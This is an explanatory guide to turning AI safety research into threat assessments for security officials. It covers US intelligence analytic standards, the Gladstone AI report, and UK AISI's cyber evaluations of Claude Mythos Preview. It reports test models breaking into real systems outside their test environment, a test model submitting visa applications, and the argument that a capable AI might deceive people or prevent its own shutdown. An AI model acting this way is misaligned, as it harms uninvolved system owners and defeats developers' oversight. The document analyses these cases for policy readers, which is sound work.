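# Presenting AI safety findings to national security and intelligence officials

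## Who are the readers, and what is a threat assessment?

National security officials have become an important audience for research on dangerous AI. The researchers build or test AI systems in companies, universities and government testing centres such as CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and they mostly write for one another. Since 2024, they and the contractors and officials who pass on their findings have increasingly recast the results as threat assessments, the form in which defence, intelligence and foreign-policy officials usually read about danger. A threat assessment is a judgement about who could cause harm, with what intent, capability and opportunity, and with what consequences.

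Most of the findings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions, such as whether it can complete a simulated attack on a computer network. A red team is a group of people with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. For example, a red team might find that it can get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent despite the developer's safeguards. Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system as a tool. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its developers' or users' intentions and that nobody can readily stop. The difference matters a great deal to an intelligence analyst, because misuse involves a human culprit who can be watched.

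### What the readers decide

Officials usually already have a decision to make when they read a warning. For example, a test might show that a frontier model can complete a simulated network attack without help. An intelligence analyst, who decides what to tell ministers and what the agencies should try to find out next, will ask whether a hostile service has the model or is close to building its equal. A defence planner, who buys equipment that will stay in use for decades, wants to know whether the result will hold for later models and on the military's own networks. Officials at a cyber agency have to choose which hospitals and power companies to warn first. Officials at a nuclear agency care far more about whether models reveal weapons knowledge that the law requires the agency to guard than about this finding. Diplomats want something they can propose to another government, perhaps an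 export control to an ally or a hotline to a rival. Legislators approve the funding, write the laws and question the heads of the agencies, so they read both the warning and the official response to it.

In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies. Its press notice for this year's public assessment, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), lists the President, the Cabinet, policymakers and members of the armed forces as the people it serves. Congress also hears the assessment in person. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, told the House intelligence committee on 19 March that she was presenting the agencies' assessments and not her own opinions, whereas researchers who testify about AI normally speak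 for themselves.

### The parts of a threat assessment

Suppose a locksmith discovers that an empty pen barrel opens a popular bicycle lock in thirty seconds. She can publish this as a finding about the lock, which anyone can repeat and which is true even if no thief ever uses it. A commuter who leaves his bicycle at a station needs to know whether anyone around there steals bicycles (intent), whether they know the trick (capability), and whether his bicycle stands unwatched for nine hours a day (opportunity). He also has to consider whether he uses that lock (vulnerability) and what he would lose if the bicycle were stolen (consequence). If nobody near the station steals bicycles, the threat is small however bad the lock is. The person who makes this assessment for him does not tell him to buy a new lock, because only he knows what else he needs the money for.

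Security officials often express risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, where threat is intent times capability. Nobody should take the arithmetic literally, but it explains a good deal about how they read, because if any factor is zero, the risk is zero. A capability evaluation supplies only the capability factor, and often only part of it, since it measures the model and provides little information about the person who would use it.

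The American public assessments illustrate this method. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) describes Iran's intent to carry out cyber attacks as persistent, and its capability as effective so far against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents, such as Albania. It cites a recent case in which a hacking group linked to Iran claimed on 11 March to have erased 200,000 systems at a US medical technology company. It also includes contrary evidence that Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyber attacks, and to respond to them, during the 12-Day War of 2025. A reader can dispute any of these points and still accept the others, and the passage makes no recommendations.

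Loss of control fits this scheme badly. An analyst assessing intent has to decide whose intent it is, and a frontier model is not the kind of actor whose messages an agency intercepts or whose leaders it profiles.

### The rules US analysts write under

The main written rules for US intelligence analysts are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current version in 2015 and has made only technical amendments since. The directive requires analysts to be objective, timely and independent of political considerations, to use all available sources, and to follow nine tradecraft standards. The standards on sources, evidence and alternatives apply most directly to AI.

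Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, including the age and completeness of the material and the access, expertise, motives and possible bias of whoever supplied it. A company's report on its own model would need such a description, because the company has the best access to the model and a commercial interest in the findings. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, explains that analysts do this so readers can judge the quality and scope of the sources for themselves.

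Analysts must also distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. When an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. For example, "The model completed the simulated attack in most runs" is information, while "A criminal gang could now do the same" is a judgement that rests on at least two assumptions: that the gang can get hold of the model and that the test network resembled a real one.

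Directive 203 also requires analysts to assess plausible rival hypotheses, particularly where uncertainty is great or an unlikely event would have a very large effect. Public assessments of a disputed scientific question, the origin of COVID-19, are a good example. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) showed readers the disagreement between agencies, which an averaged verdict would have hidden. The National Intelligence Council and four agencies judged natural exposure to an infected animal most likely, the Department of Energy and the FBI judged a laboratory incident most likely, and the CIA and one other agency could not decide. The 2025 *Annual Threat Assessment* recorded that the CIA had come to think a research-related origin more likely than a natural one.

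The directive fixes the vocabulary of probability too. Analysts who express a likelihood must use these terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
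| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

A researcher who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" may mean a one-in-a-thousand chance, but an intelligence reader who goes by the scale will take it to mean between one in five and nearly one in two. The scale has no term for anything below one per cent. Analysts rate their confidence separately, based on the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, so they can think an event likely but have low confidence in that view. The directive forbids them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

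Analysts may discuss policy implications and what affects the opportunities for action, but they may not shape an assessment to advocate a policy. An ombudsman at ODNI hears complaints about politicisation. Many AI safety papers end with recommendations, which an analyst would have to remove before using the rest.

These standards bind only the intelligence agencies. *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) describes a February 2020 meeting at which experts compared practice among US agencies, private firms, universities and the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). They found limited common ground in how these groups work, but they agreed that the directive's underlying concepts apply outside government. A laboratory or contractor can therefore adopt the standards, but no one checks whether it has.

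### Estimates, annual assessments and contractors' reports

News stories often attribute a warning about AI to "a US government report", which can mean documents with very different levels of authority. An intelligence estimate answers one question in depth, such as whether a country is building a particular weapon. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), drafts it with the intelligence agencies. Agencies that disagree can record their dissent, and the finished estimate is normally classified.

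The annual threat assessment is a public survey of the whole world in thirty or forty pages. ODNI produces it because a statute, Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, calls for it, and concentrates on the most direct and serious threats of roughly the coming year. It carries the agencies' collective judgement, but in a few sentences per subject, and the council offers policymakers more in a classified setting. (Classified information is open only to people with a clearance and a need to know.)

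A contractor's report is one that an agency pays a company or research institute to write. The agency need not agree with its conclusions, Directive 203 does not govern it, and its authors can recommend policy. The report on advanced AI that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department in 2024 is one example, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the view of US intelligence.

### What the annual assessments say about AI

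The 2026 edition draws on information up to 14 March of that year and gives AI about one page, at the start of a chapter on technological challenges. Most of the page is about which country leads in AI. ODNI argues that leading gives the United States a first-mover advantage and that other powers' progress is challenging it. The United States and China both give priority to making advanced chips at home. ODNI calls China "the most capable competitor" and says it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. On military and intelligence uses, ODNI says AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars and could help to design weapons, affect cyber attack and defence, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

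Two sentences touch on control. In one, ODNI calls it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used", which reads more like advice than assessment and is odd in a document of this kind. In the other, which directly follows the military and intelligence uses, ODNI calls for careful engineering to "mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before those uses become widespread. Unlike the Iran passage, neither sentence describes a threat with an actor, a likelihood, a date or a consequence. The autonomy also seems to be that of a government's own tools, such as a drone or a targeting aid, more than that of a frontier model that escapes its developer's control. The document does not list loss of control, as AI researchers use the term, among the threats it names.

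Misuse hardly appears either. The chapters on cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI, although ODNI warns in the weapons chapter that synthetic biology and genomic editing could lead to novel biological threats. On the AI page, the analysts name no source and use none of the likelihood terms from Directive 203, though they use those terms freely elsewhere, as when they write that hostile cyber actors "almost certainly" will carry on.

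The title of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) goes further than the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment itself, whose list of top concerns for the US homeland includes organised crime, drugs, terrorism, major power competition and weapons of mass destruction, but not AI. The article's summary line, which mentions AI in combat and in economic competition and nothing on disinformation, is closer to the text. In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) reads the edition as a structural shift towards treating technological rivalry as geopolitical competition. She is right about the emphasis, but "shift" is harder to defend because the competition is not new.

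ODNI organized its 2025 threat assessment by perpetrator, discussed AI only under China and Russia, and did not mention loss of control over AI. It wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to spread fake news, imitate personas and enable attack networks. It also wrote that Russia was making deepfakes to spread misinformation.

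The 2024 edition comes closest to the concerns of safety researchers. In a section on disruptive technology, ODNI listed "unintended consequences" of progress in AI, including rampant deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses, and new chemical weapons. The list covers misuse and its effects, but not a model that acts against its developers. Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, highlighted the section's opening judgement that AI and biotechnology were spreading so fast that it was hard for companies and governments to shape norms for them.

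The threat assessment's format, which covers about the next year and usually focuses on an adversary, is a weak explanation for the absence of loss of control. In 2026 ODNI projected missile numbers to 2035 and gave quantum computing its own section, which covers the threat from a code-breaking machine that no country has yet built. In 2024 it devoted whole sections to extreme weather and emerging diseases, which have no intent. So there was room for a danger that is distant, uncertain and not caused by an adversary. The analysts may have judged loss of control too small to include, not assessed it, or assessed it only in secret, and the public editions do not show which.

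## What have government-commissioned reports on AI risk said?

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that the company Gladstone AI finished for the US State Department in February 2024, treats loss of control as one of two main dangers. The annual threat assessments do not mention loss of control. The report argues that advanced AI creates risks like those of weapons of mass destruction, and that Congress should set up an agency to license its development. The government has adopted very little of this plan. In October 2026 it ordered two new reports on AI risk, one of which covers some of the same topics.

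### How Gladstone AI got the contract

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had founded an AI company, concluded from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 that models would keep becoming much more capable as they grew larger. They left their company and, VentureBeat reported, spent the next year researching AI safety and briefing senior security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris recalled that they then came across a team at the State Department that took the growth of these models seriously. The department commissioned the assessment about a month before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Gladstone, which then had four people, won the contract, which VentureBeat reported was worth $250,000.

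So the department hired people who were already telling officials that the danger was serious. This is common with consultants and doesn't make their conclusions wrong, but an intelligence analyst describing the source would have to mention it. The analyst would also have to mention that the third author, the former Defense Department official Mark Beall, left Gladstone to run a super PAC (a campaign group that can spend without limit on elections) devoted to AI safety. He launched it on 11 March 2024, the day Gladstone published the report. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the founders wanted to give the government advice independent of both big technology companies and groups with ideological biases, but their independence from such groups is harder to accept than their independence from the companies.

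### Weaponization and loss of control

The report defines weaponization as the most severe misuse of AI. Its examples include AI systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws, run disinformation campaigns, or help to design biological weapons. It defines loss of control as the possibility that a future system could become so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain it. The report argues that a very competent system with the wrong goal would look for effective ways to reach it, and that gaining power helps with almost any goal. Such a system might therefore deceive people or prevent them from switching it off.

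The report traces both dangers to competition. Companies racing to build human-level AI have reason to prioritize capability over safety and security. Poor safety work makes loss of control more likely, and poor security lets a foreign government steal a model and use it against the United States. Both risks grow as more countries and companies acquire such models.

The evidence for this in the executive summary is thin. The sentence that compares AI with weapons of mass destruction cites four sources: an earlier survey by the same authors for the same project, a theoretical paper on power-seeking, a tweet about malware by Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Of the summary's fourteen references, five are news articles, four are documents from AI companies, and none is a capability evaluation. Few such evaluations existed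 in 2023, so the authors could hardly have relied on them, and VentureBeat noted that no AI system could yet fully carry out the attacks they described. They gave the State Department a forecast that depended on models continuing to improve quickly and on nobody finding a reliable way to control them, and they called the timescale and degree of risk "highly uncertain".

### Breakout timelines

The most original part of the report is a measure adapted from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Harris and colleagues define an AI breakout timeline as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system that equals the current state of the art, under assumptions that experts have checked.

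A group's breakout time is the amount of computation needed to train a model divided by the amount its chips can do each month. If a model takes 36 units and the group can manage two units a month, its breakout time is 18 months. If someone then finds a training method that needs half as much computation, the time falls to nine months, even with no new chips. A regulator who wants to keep it at 18 months would have to halve the number of chips the group can use.

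Officials can plan around breakout time. Contingency planners can say how much warning they need, and the regulator can set its limits accordingly. The report gives the example of rules that would keep the breakout time for a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, at 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

The measure only covers training a model from scratch. Someone who steals a finished model, or downloads one that its developer has published, doesn't need to train anything. In July 2024, Meta released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a system that roughly matched GPT-4. After that, anyone with enough hardware to run the system could download a rough equivalent of GPT-4. The measure is therefore useful for the newest models while their developers keep them secure, but it is almost useless for older ones.

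### The plan

The authors thought that AI was moving too fast for ordinary lawmaking. They wanted the President to impose temporary safeguards within one to three years, which would give Congress time to write permanent law and diplomats time to negotiate. They divided the work into five "lines of effort":

| Line of effort | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Interim safeguards | An observatory to track advanced AI; mandatory safeguards for developers; a task force to oversee them; controls on the supply chain, including exports |
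| Preparedness | Training for officials; a list of warning signs for AI incidents; contingency plans |
| Research | Public money for safety research; safety and security standards |
| Regulation | An agency with the power to make rules and issue licences; civil and criminal liability; emergency powers |
| International regime | Safeguards in international law; an agency to verify that countries keep to them; joint supply-chain controls with allies |

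The full report included harsher proposals. It suggested a legal limit on the computing power developers may use to train a model, and urged officials to consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, with prison as a possible penalty.

### How the headlines treated the disclaimer

The report's first page states that its authors are responsible for the contents and that their views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. Headlines about the report did not make this clear. WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* is accurate about who paid, but it implies that the administration endorses the warning. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) is more misleading because its full title continues "AI is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction", which presents as actual weapons what the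 report called new categories of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risks.

Gladstone's phrase makes the mistake easy because it is awkward, and people who shorten it will drop the suffix. Researchers who write for officials should probably assume that a busy reader will remember the noun without its qualification.

### Is AI like a weapon of mass destruction?

The "WMD-enabling" half of the phrase is easier to defend. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent, the weapon is an ordinary chemical weapon that the model contributed to making. Researchers can study experimentally whether models give that kind of help.

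The term "WMD-like" implies that the AI system itself is the dangerous object. The comparison works well for theft and proliferation. Weapons programmes and advanced AI both take years of expensive work, and a rival can skip much of it by stealing the results. WORLD noted that, around the time the report came out, the Justice Department charged a Chinese national with trying to steal AI secrets for two Chinese companies. Weapons programmes and advanced AI also depend on supplies that a few countries can restrict, such as enriched uranium for weapons and advanced chips for AI. Some mistakes are also permanent. Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that a company that publishes a model cannot take it back if someone later adapts it as a weapon.

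A model is much easier to copy than a nuclear warhead. A country that wants a second warhead must produce more plutonium or uranium, and inspectors can look for the factories. A model's weights are a file, so a second copy costs almost nothing and fits on a few disks. Controls can work while a developer is training or guarding a model, but they mostly stop working once the weights leak. This is a reason to take Gladstone's proposals on security and chips more seriously than any plan to find and remove copies later.

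Civilian use is another difficulty. Nuclear power stations run on uranium at a much lower enrichment than a typical bomb needs, and inspectors can measure the difference. A general-purpose model has no comparable dividing line. If it can find a flaw in a hospital's software so that the owner can repair it, it can also find that flaw for a criminal. Jeremie Harris acknowledged to GZERO Media that the capabilities that make AI promising also make it risky.

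It is also unknown how much harm an AI catastrophe would cause. Physicists can state a bomb's yield in kilotons and estimate the deaths in a given city. A capability evaluation might show that a model completes more steps of a simulated attack than its predecessor, but there is no accepted way to convert those steps into casualties. A defence planner who hears "WMD" will expect an estimate of this kind, and Gladstone could not provide one.

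Loss of control fits the comparison worst, because a bomb has no aims of its own. The danger Gladstone describes under this heading comes from the AI system's own behaviour, so even perfect security against theft would not remove it. With the analogy in mind, officials can use familiar tools against weaponization, such as export controls and inspections, but they may wrongly think they have also dealt with loss of control.

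### Criticisms and replies

The report draws on conversations with more than 200 people, a number that appeared in much of the coverage. They came from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI laboratories, and the summary names none of them. Anonymity let laboratory staff speak about their employers, but it also means readers cannot tell how many of the 200 shared the alarming views or what they knew at first hand. Its authors also chose whom to interview, so the number does not make the report a survey of expert opinion.

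Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that he and his colleagues already knew the main contributors to the field and deliberately included sceptics. They also held workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction red-teamed the analysis and recommendations. This is a strength, and few AI safety papers go through anything similar. It would count for more if he had described what the specialists objected to and what changed as a result.

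A sceptical reader may still suspect hype. In the same interview, Harris allowed that the authors could not be certain, but said that a growing body of data suggested the risks could reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. His remarks do not include that data. He said he wanted to introduce common-sense safeguards, not stop AI development. That is a fair description of the plan, which would have allowed development to continue under licence.

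Harris and colleagues conceded that some of their measures were unprecedented and that some recommendations might be flawed, and asked specialists to check them. They also listed harm to innovation from excessive regulation among the difficulties. They argued that a wide margin of safety was justified because the worst outcomes would be extreme and irreversible. How persuasive this is depends on how probable one thinks those outcomes are, and the summary gives no estimate. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raised a more practical objection. He told TIME in March 2024 that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on computing power.

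### What became of the recommendations

Allen was right. Congress created no licensing agency. In January 2025, Donald Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to the White House, according to the Associated Press story *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026), published in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

Licensing came up again in 2026. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes "a brief flirtation" within the administration with licensing the most powerful models, which ended in the much milder order Trump signed on 2 June. Under that order, developers can choose to let the government examine certain models before release and to work with it on which partners get early access. A one-page summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) notes that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing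 or preclearance.

Observers disagree about how much this changed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the order and a national security memorandum that followed days later as signs of a more cautious, custodial stance. CSIS sees an administration with little interest in regulation that felt it had to show some action. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had hastily dismantled. Klare is right if the policy is compared with that of early 2025, but CSIS describes it better if it is compared with Gladstone's plan, because that plan's central idea was compulsory safeguards.

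The proposals for more government expertise did somewhat better, though not well. CAISI does some of what Gladstone wanted from an AI observatory, and the State Department now has a Bureau of Emerging Threats. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* complains that neither has a basis in statute or appropriate funding. The United States does restrict exports of advanced chips to China, but it introduced those restrictions in October 2022, before Gladstone started work. No international agency verifies AI safeguards.

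Gladstone may have had more influence through its briefings than through the plan. In a Gladstone AI press release for a later guide for Congress, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credits the company with bringing the department's leaders up to speed on advanced AI well before ChatGPT. A testimonial in a company's own publicity is weak evidence, but it fits what Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat. He said that before ChatGPT, almost any policymaker would take a safety researcher's findings seriously if he explained them clearly. Afterwards, by his account, the subject became polarised between companies that lobbied for light regulation and people who wanted to stop AI progress, and it became harder to win support for realistic proposals.

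### Reports with a narrower task

Other commissioned reports from the same period are less alarming, largely because they were asked for on a different question. Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how AI could help counter such threats. The task did not include loss of control. The department wrote the report itself and published it in 2024, so a journalist can cite it, unlike Gladstone's report, as a government department's view.

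The research institute RAND wrote its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) for the same department, after Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring an assessment of such risks. The report covers AI along with nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Covering them together is useful because readers can see which risks have a measured frequency and which rest on expert judgement. Geologists can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt from the traces of past eruptions, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

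The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the method least like Gladstone's. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the published research on general-purpose AI for a group of governments and international organisations. The report covers both misuse and loss of control, describes where experts disagree, and does not recommend particular policies. An intelligence analyst would find that format familiar, but unlike Gladstone's list of recommendations, it gives ministers no specific actions to take.

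### The Super Intelligence Force and the pending reports

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump called it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press account in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to the President and his chief of staff, and its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect the interests of Americans. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

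Clayton is a striking choice because he oversees analysts who are not allowed to shape an assessment to advocate a policy. As head of the Force, he must both assess the risks and recommend what the government should do about them. He had a view on what the government should do before the work began. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high", a version of the race argument.

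Gladstone had also proposed a task force, which would oversee mandatory safeguards for developers. Officials told the Journal that this one's charter has it defer to industry as the main manager of risk. It will review the risks and how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that the government can make under its existing powers.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted the charter, which started a 120-day period. That period ends on 12 February 2027 unless it is extended, which the charter allows. By then the Force must report on the risks of AI and on how much responsibility the federal government should take for the technology, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

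At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a second report, from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump had appointed the council's first members in March (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). The council will examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last item could lead to an official assessment of loss of control, which the public threat assessments have not provided. It could also refer to more ordinary questions, such as who has access to a model and who pays when it causes damage.

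CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that, according to Clayton, David Sacks will lead a risk study. Sacks is a venture capitalist who used to be Trump's AI adviser and is now co-chair of the council. Readers of the finished report will want to know about his investments for the same reason that readers of Gladstone's report should know about Beall's super PAC.

The most practical work so far concerns incident reporting. Michael is to design a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). It resembles the warning framework Gladstone wanted, although no official has credited the company. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate delayed notification, and that the Force's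 first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. But the members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, so for now either agency could punish a company that reports late only if the company had broken an existing law.

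In early November the White House said little more than that Trump had established the Force and commissioned the council's report. The same Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the testing centre, which the government has renamed CAISSI, has about $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders will therefore have fewer of the government's own test results to compare with any the council uses.

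## How does a test result become a threat claim?

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and given it only to vetted partners, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An official who reads about the test will want to know whether a hospital or a ministry is now in more danger. That depends on how closely the test resembled real conditions, who could get access to the model, which targets would be weak enough, and how much harm an attack would do. UK AISI did not set out to measure most of these things.

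### What UK AISI found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from a first look at the network to full control of it, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps overall. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of that network, so the institute did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

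In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the April and May versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between three and six successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version probably is better, since it also finished a simulation that the older one had failed to finish, but these results don't support the claim that the model became twice as dangerous in a month.

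The AI Security Institute's staff told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had got it inside, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test may also have understated what the model can do, because the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and expected better results with a higher cap.

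Journalists turned the April post into different stories. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word does not appear in the institute's post. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn wrote that it was too early to tell, and the line under his headline describes the model as struggling with "real-world attack chains", which the institute had not tested. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, is less dramatic but much better because it includes the most important condition, "weakly defended".

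### From the result to the threat

A threat claim based on a test depends on five statements, and each needs its own evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model did this in a test | Number of attempts, help given, computing budget, what counted as success |
| It would also work outside the test | Trials against active defenders, tests on real networks, investigated incidents |
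| Someone hostile can use it | Who has the model or its equal, how well the safeguards hold, signs of intent |
| Some targets are weak enough | Surveys of how organisations repair and monitor their networks |
| Success would do serious harm | Records of past attacks, including what stopped working and for how long |

UK AISI supplied good evidence for the first statement and acknowledged that it had little for the second. Some evidence for the second emerged by accident in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes three cases in which models that Anthropic was testing got into systems outside the test. In one, code written by Mythos 5, a later model in the same family, ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one that belonged to a security company. In another, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before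 it got into one company's application. These cases show that models of this kind can break into some real systems, but one success after 9,000 scans is worrying mainly if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. It is much weaker evidence that a foreign intelligence service could use such a model to break into one particular ministry.

The third statement concerns the people who might use the model. According to International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, about 200 organisations in 15 countries had access to Mythos by late May through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for letting companies find flaws in their own software. None of them is an obvious enemy, but outsiders can get around such restrictions. In International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI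 cyber official, noted that hackers already buy American identities to get access to restricted models. GPT-5.5 also matched the April score within weeks, so an attacker might not need Mythos.

Evidence on targets is mixed because defenders have the model too. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Finding real flaws supports the fourth statement, but repairing them weakens it. The repairs don't protect a hospital that never installs updates.

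UK AISI's simulated company had no customers or patients, so an analyst has to estimate the harm from a successful attack by looking at past attacks on real organisations.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports some sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a reasonable point against anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about what the models can do, because criminals may not have tried to use them, safeguards may have blocked attempts, or victims may not have noticed attacks yet.

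A chain like this is easy to overstate even when every link is sound. Suppose an analyst accepts the test result and rates each of the four remaining statements "likely", given the ones before it. On the scale in Directive 203, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, so the probability that all four are true is between 9 and 41 per cent, which is "very unlikely" or "unlikely" on the same scale. A reader who has just read "likely" four times will probably think the whole chain is likely. This calculation is for one attacker and one target. A criminal gang that will take any victim gets many chances, so it may well be likely that somebody somewhere succeeds. The note has to make clear whether its estimate is for one attacker against one target or for any attack succeeding anywhere.

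### What Senator Warner said the general told him

The most widely repeated claim about Mythos came from a test that the government has never published. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that the government should require the most advanced models to be tested before release.

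He was speaking in an open session of the Senate Banking Committee. The witnesses listed on the committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) page came from a trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now, so none of them could confirm or correct a story about classified networks. His sentence leaves out nearly everything an analyst would ask, including which systems the testers tried, whether they started inside the network, how much of the work people or other tools did, and what counts as breaking in. Rudd may have explained all this in private.

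Warner had made a similar claim in April. In Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’*, he spoke of the tool's ability to "literally break into almost any of our most secure systems", without a source. By June the claim was about something the model had done, rather than what it could do, and was attributed to a general. Warner may already have known about the tests in April, or he may have interpreted Rudd's account to fit a view he already held. Public information doesn't establish which.

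Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, then quoted the June remark in an article about the US restrictions on exporting the model. He quoted it accurately and named both men, but he added no caveats about the conditions of the test. Over the weekend of 20 and 21 June the line spread widely, and it changed as it went:

- Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* turned "our classified systems", which could mean the whole government's, into the NSA's own. It did keep "reportedly" and the fact that this was a red-team test.
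- Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, lost "almost" in the headline, although the word survives in the text below it. She did not mention a test, and called what happened a "breach".
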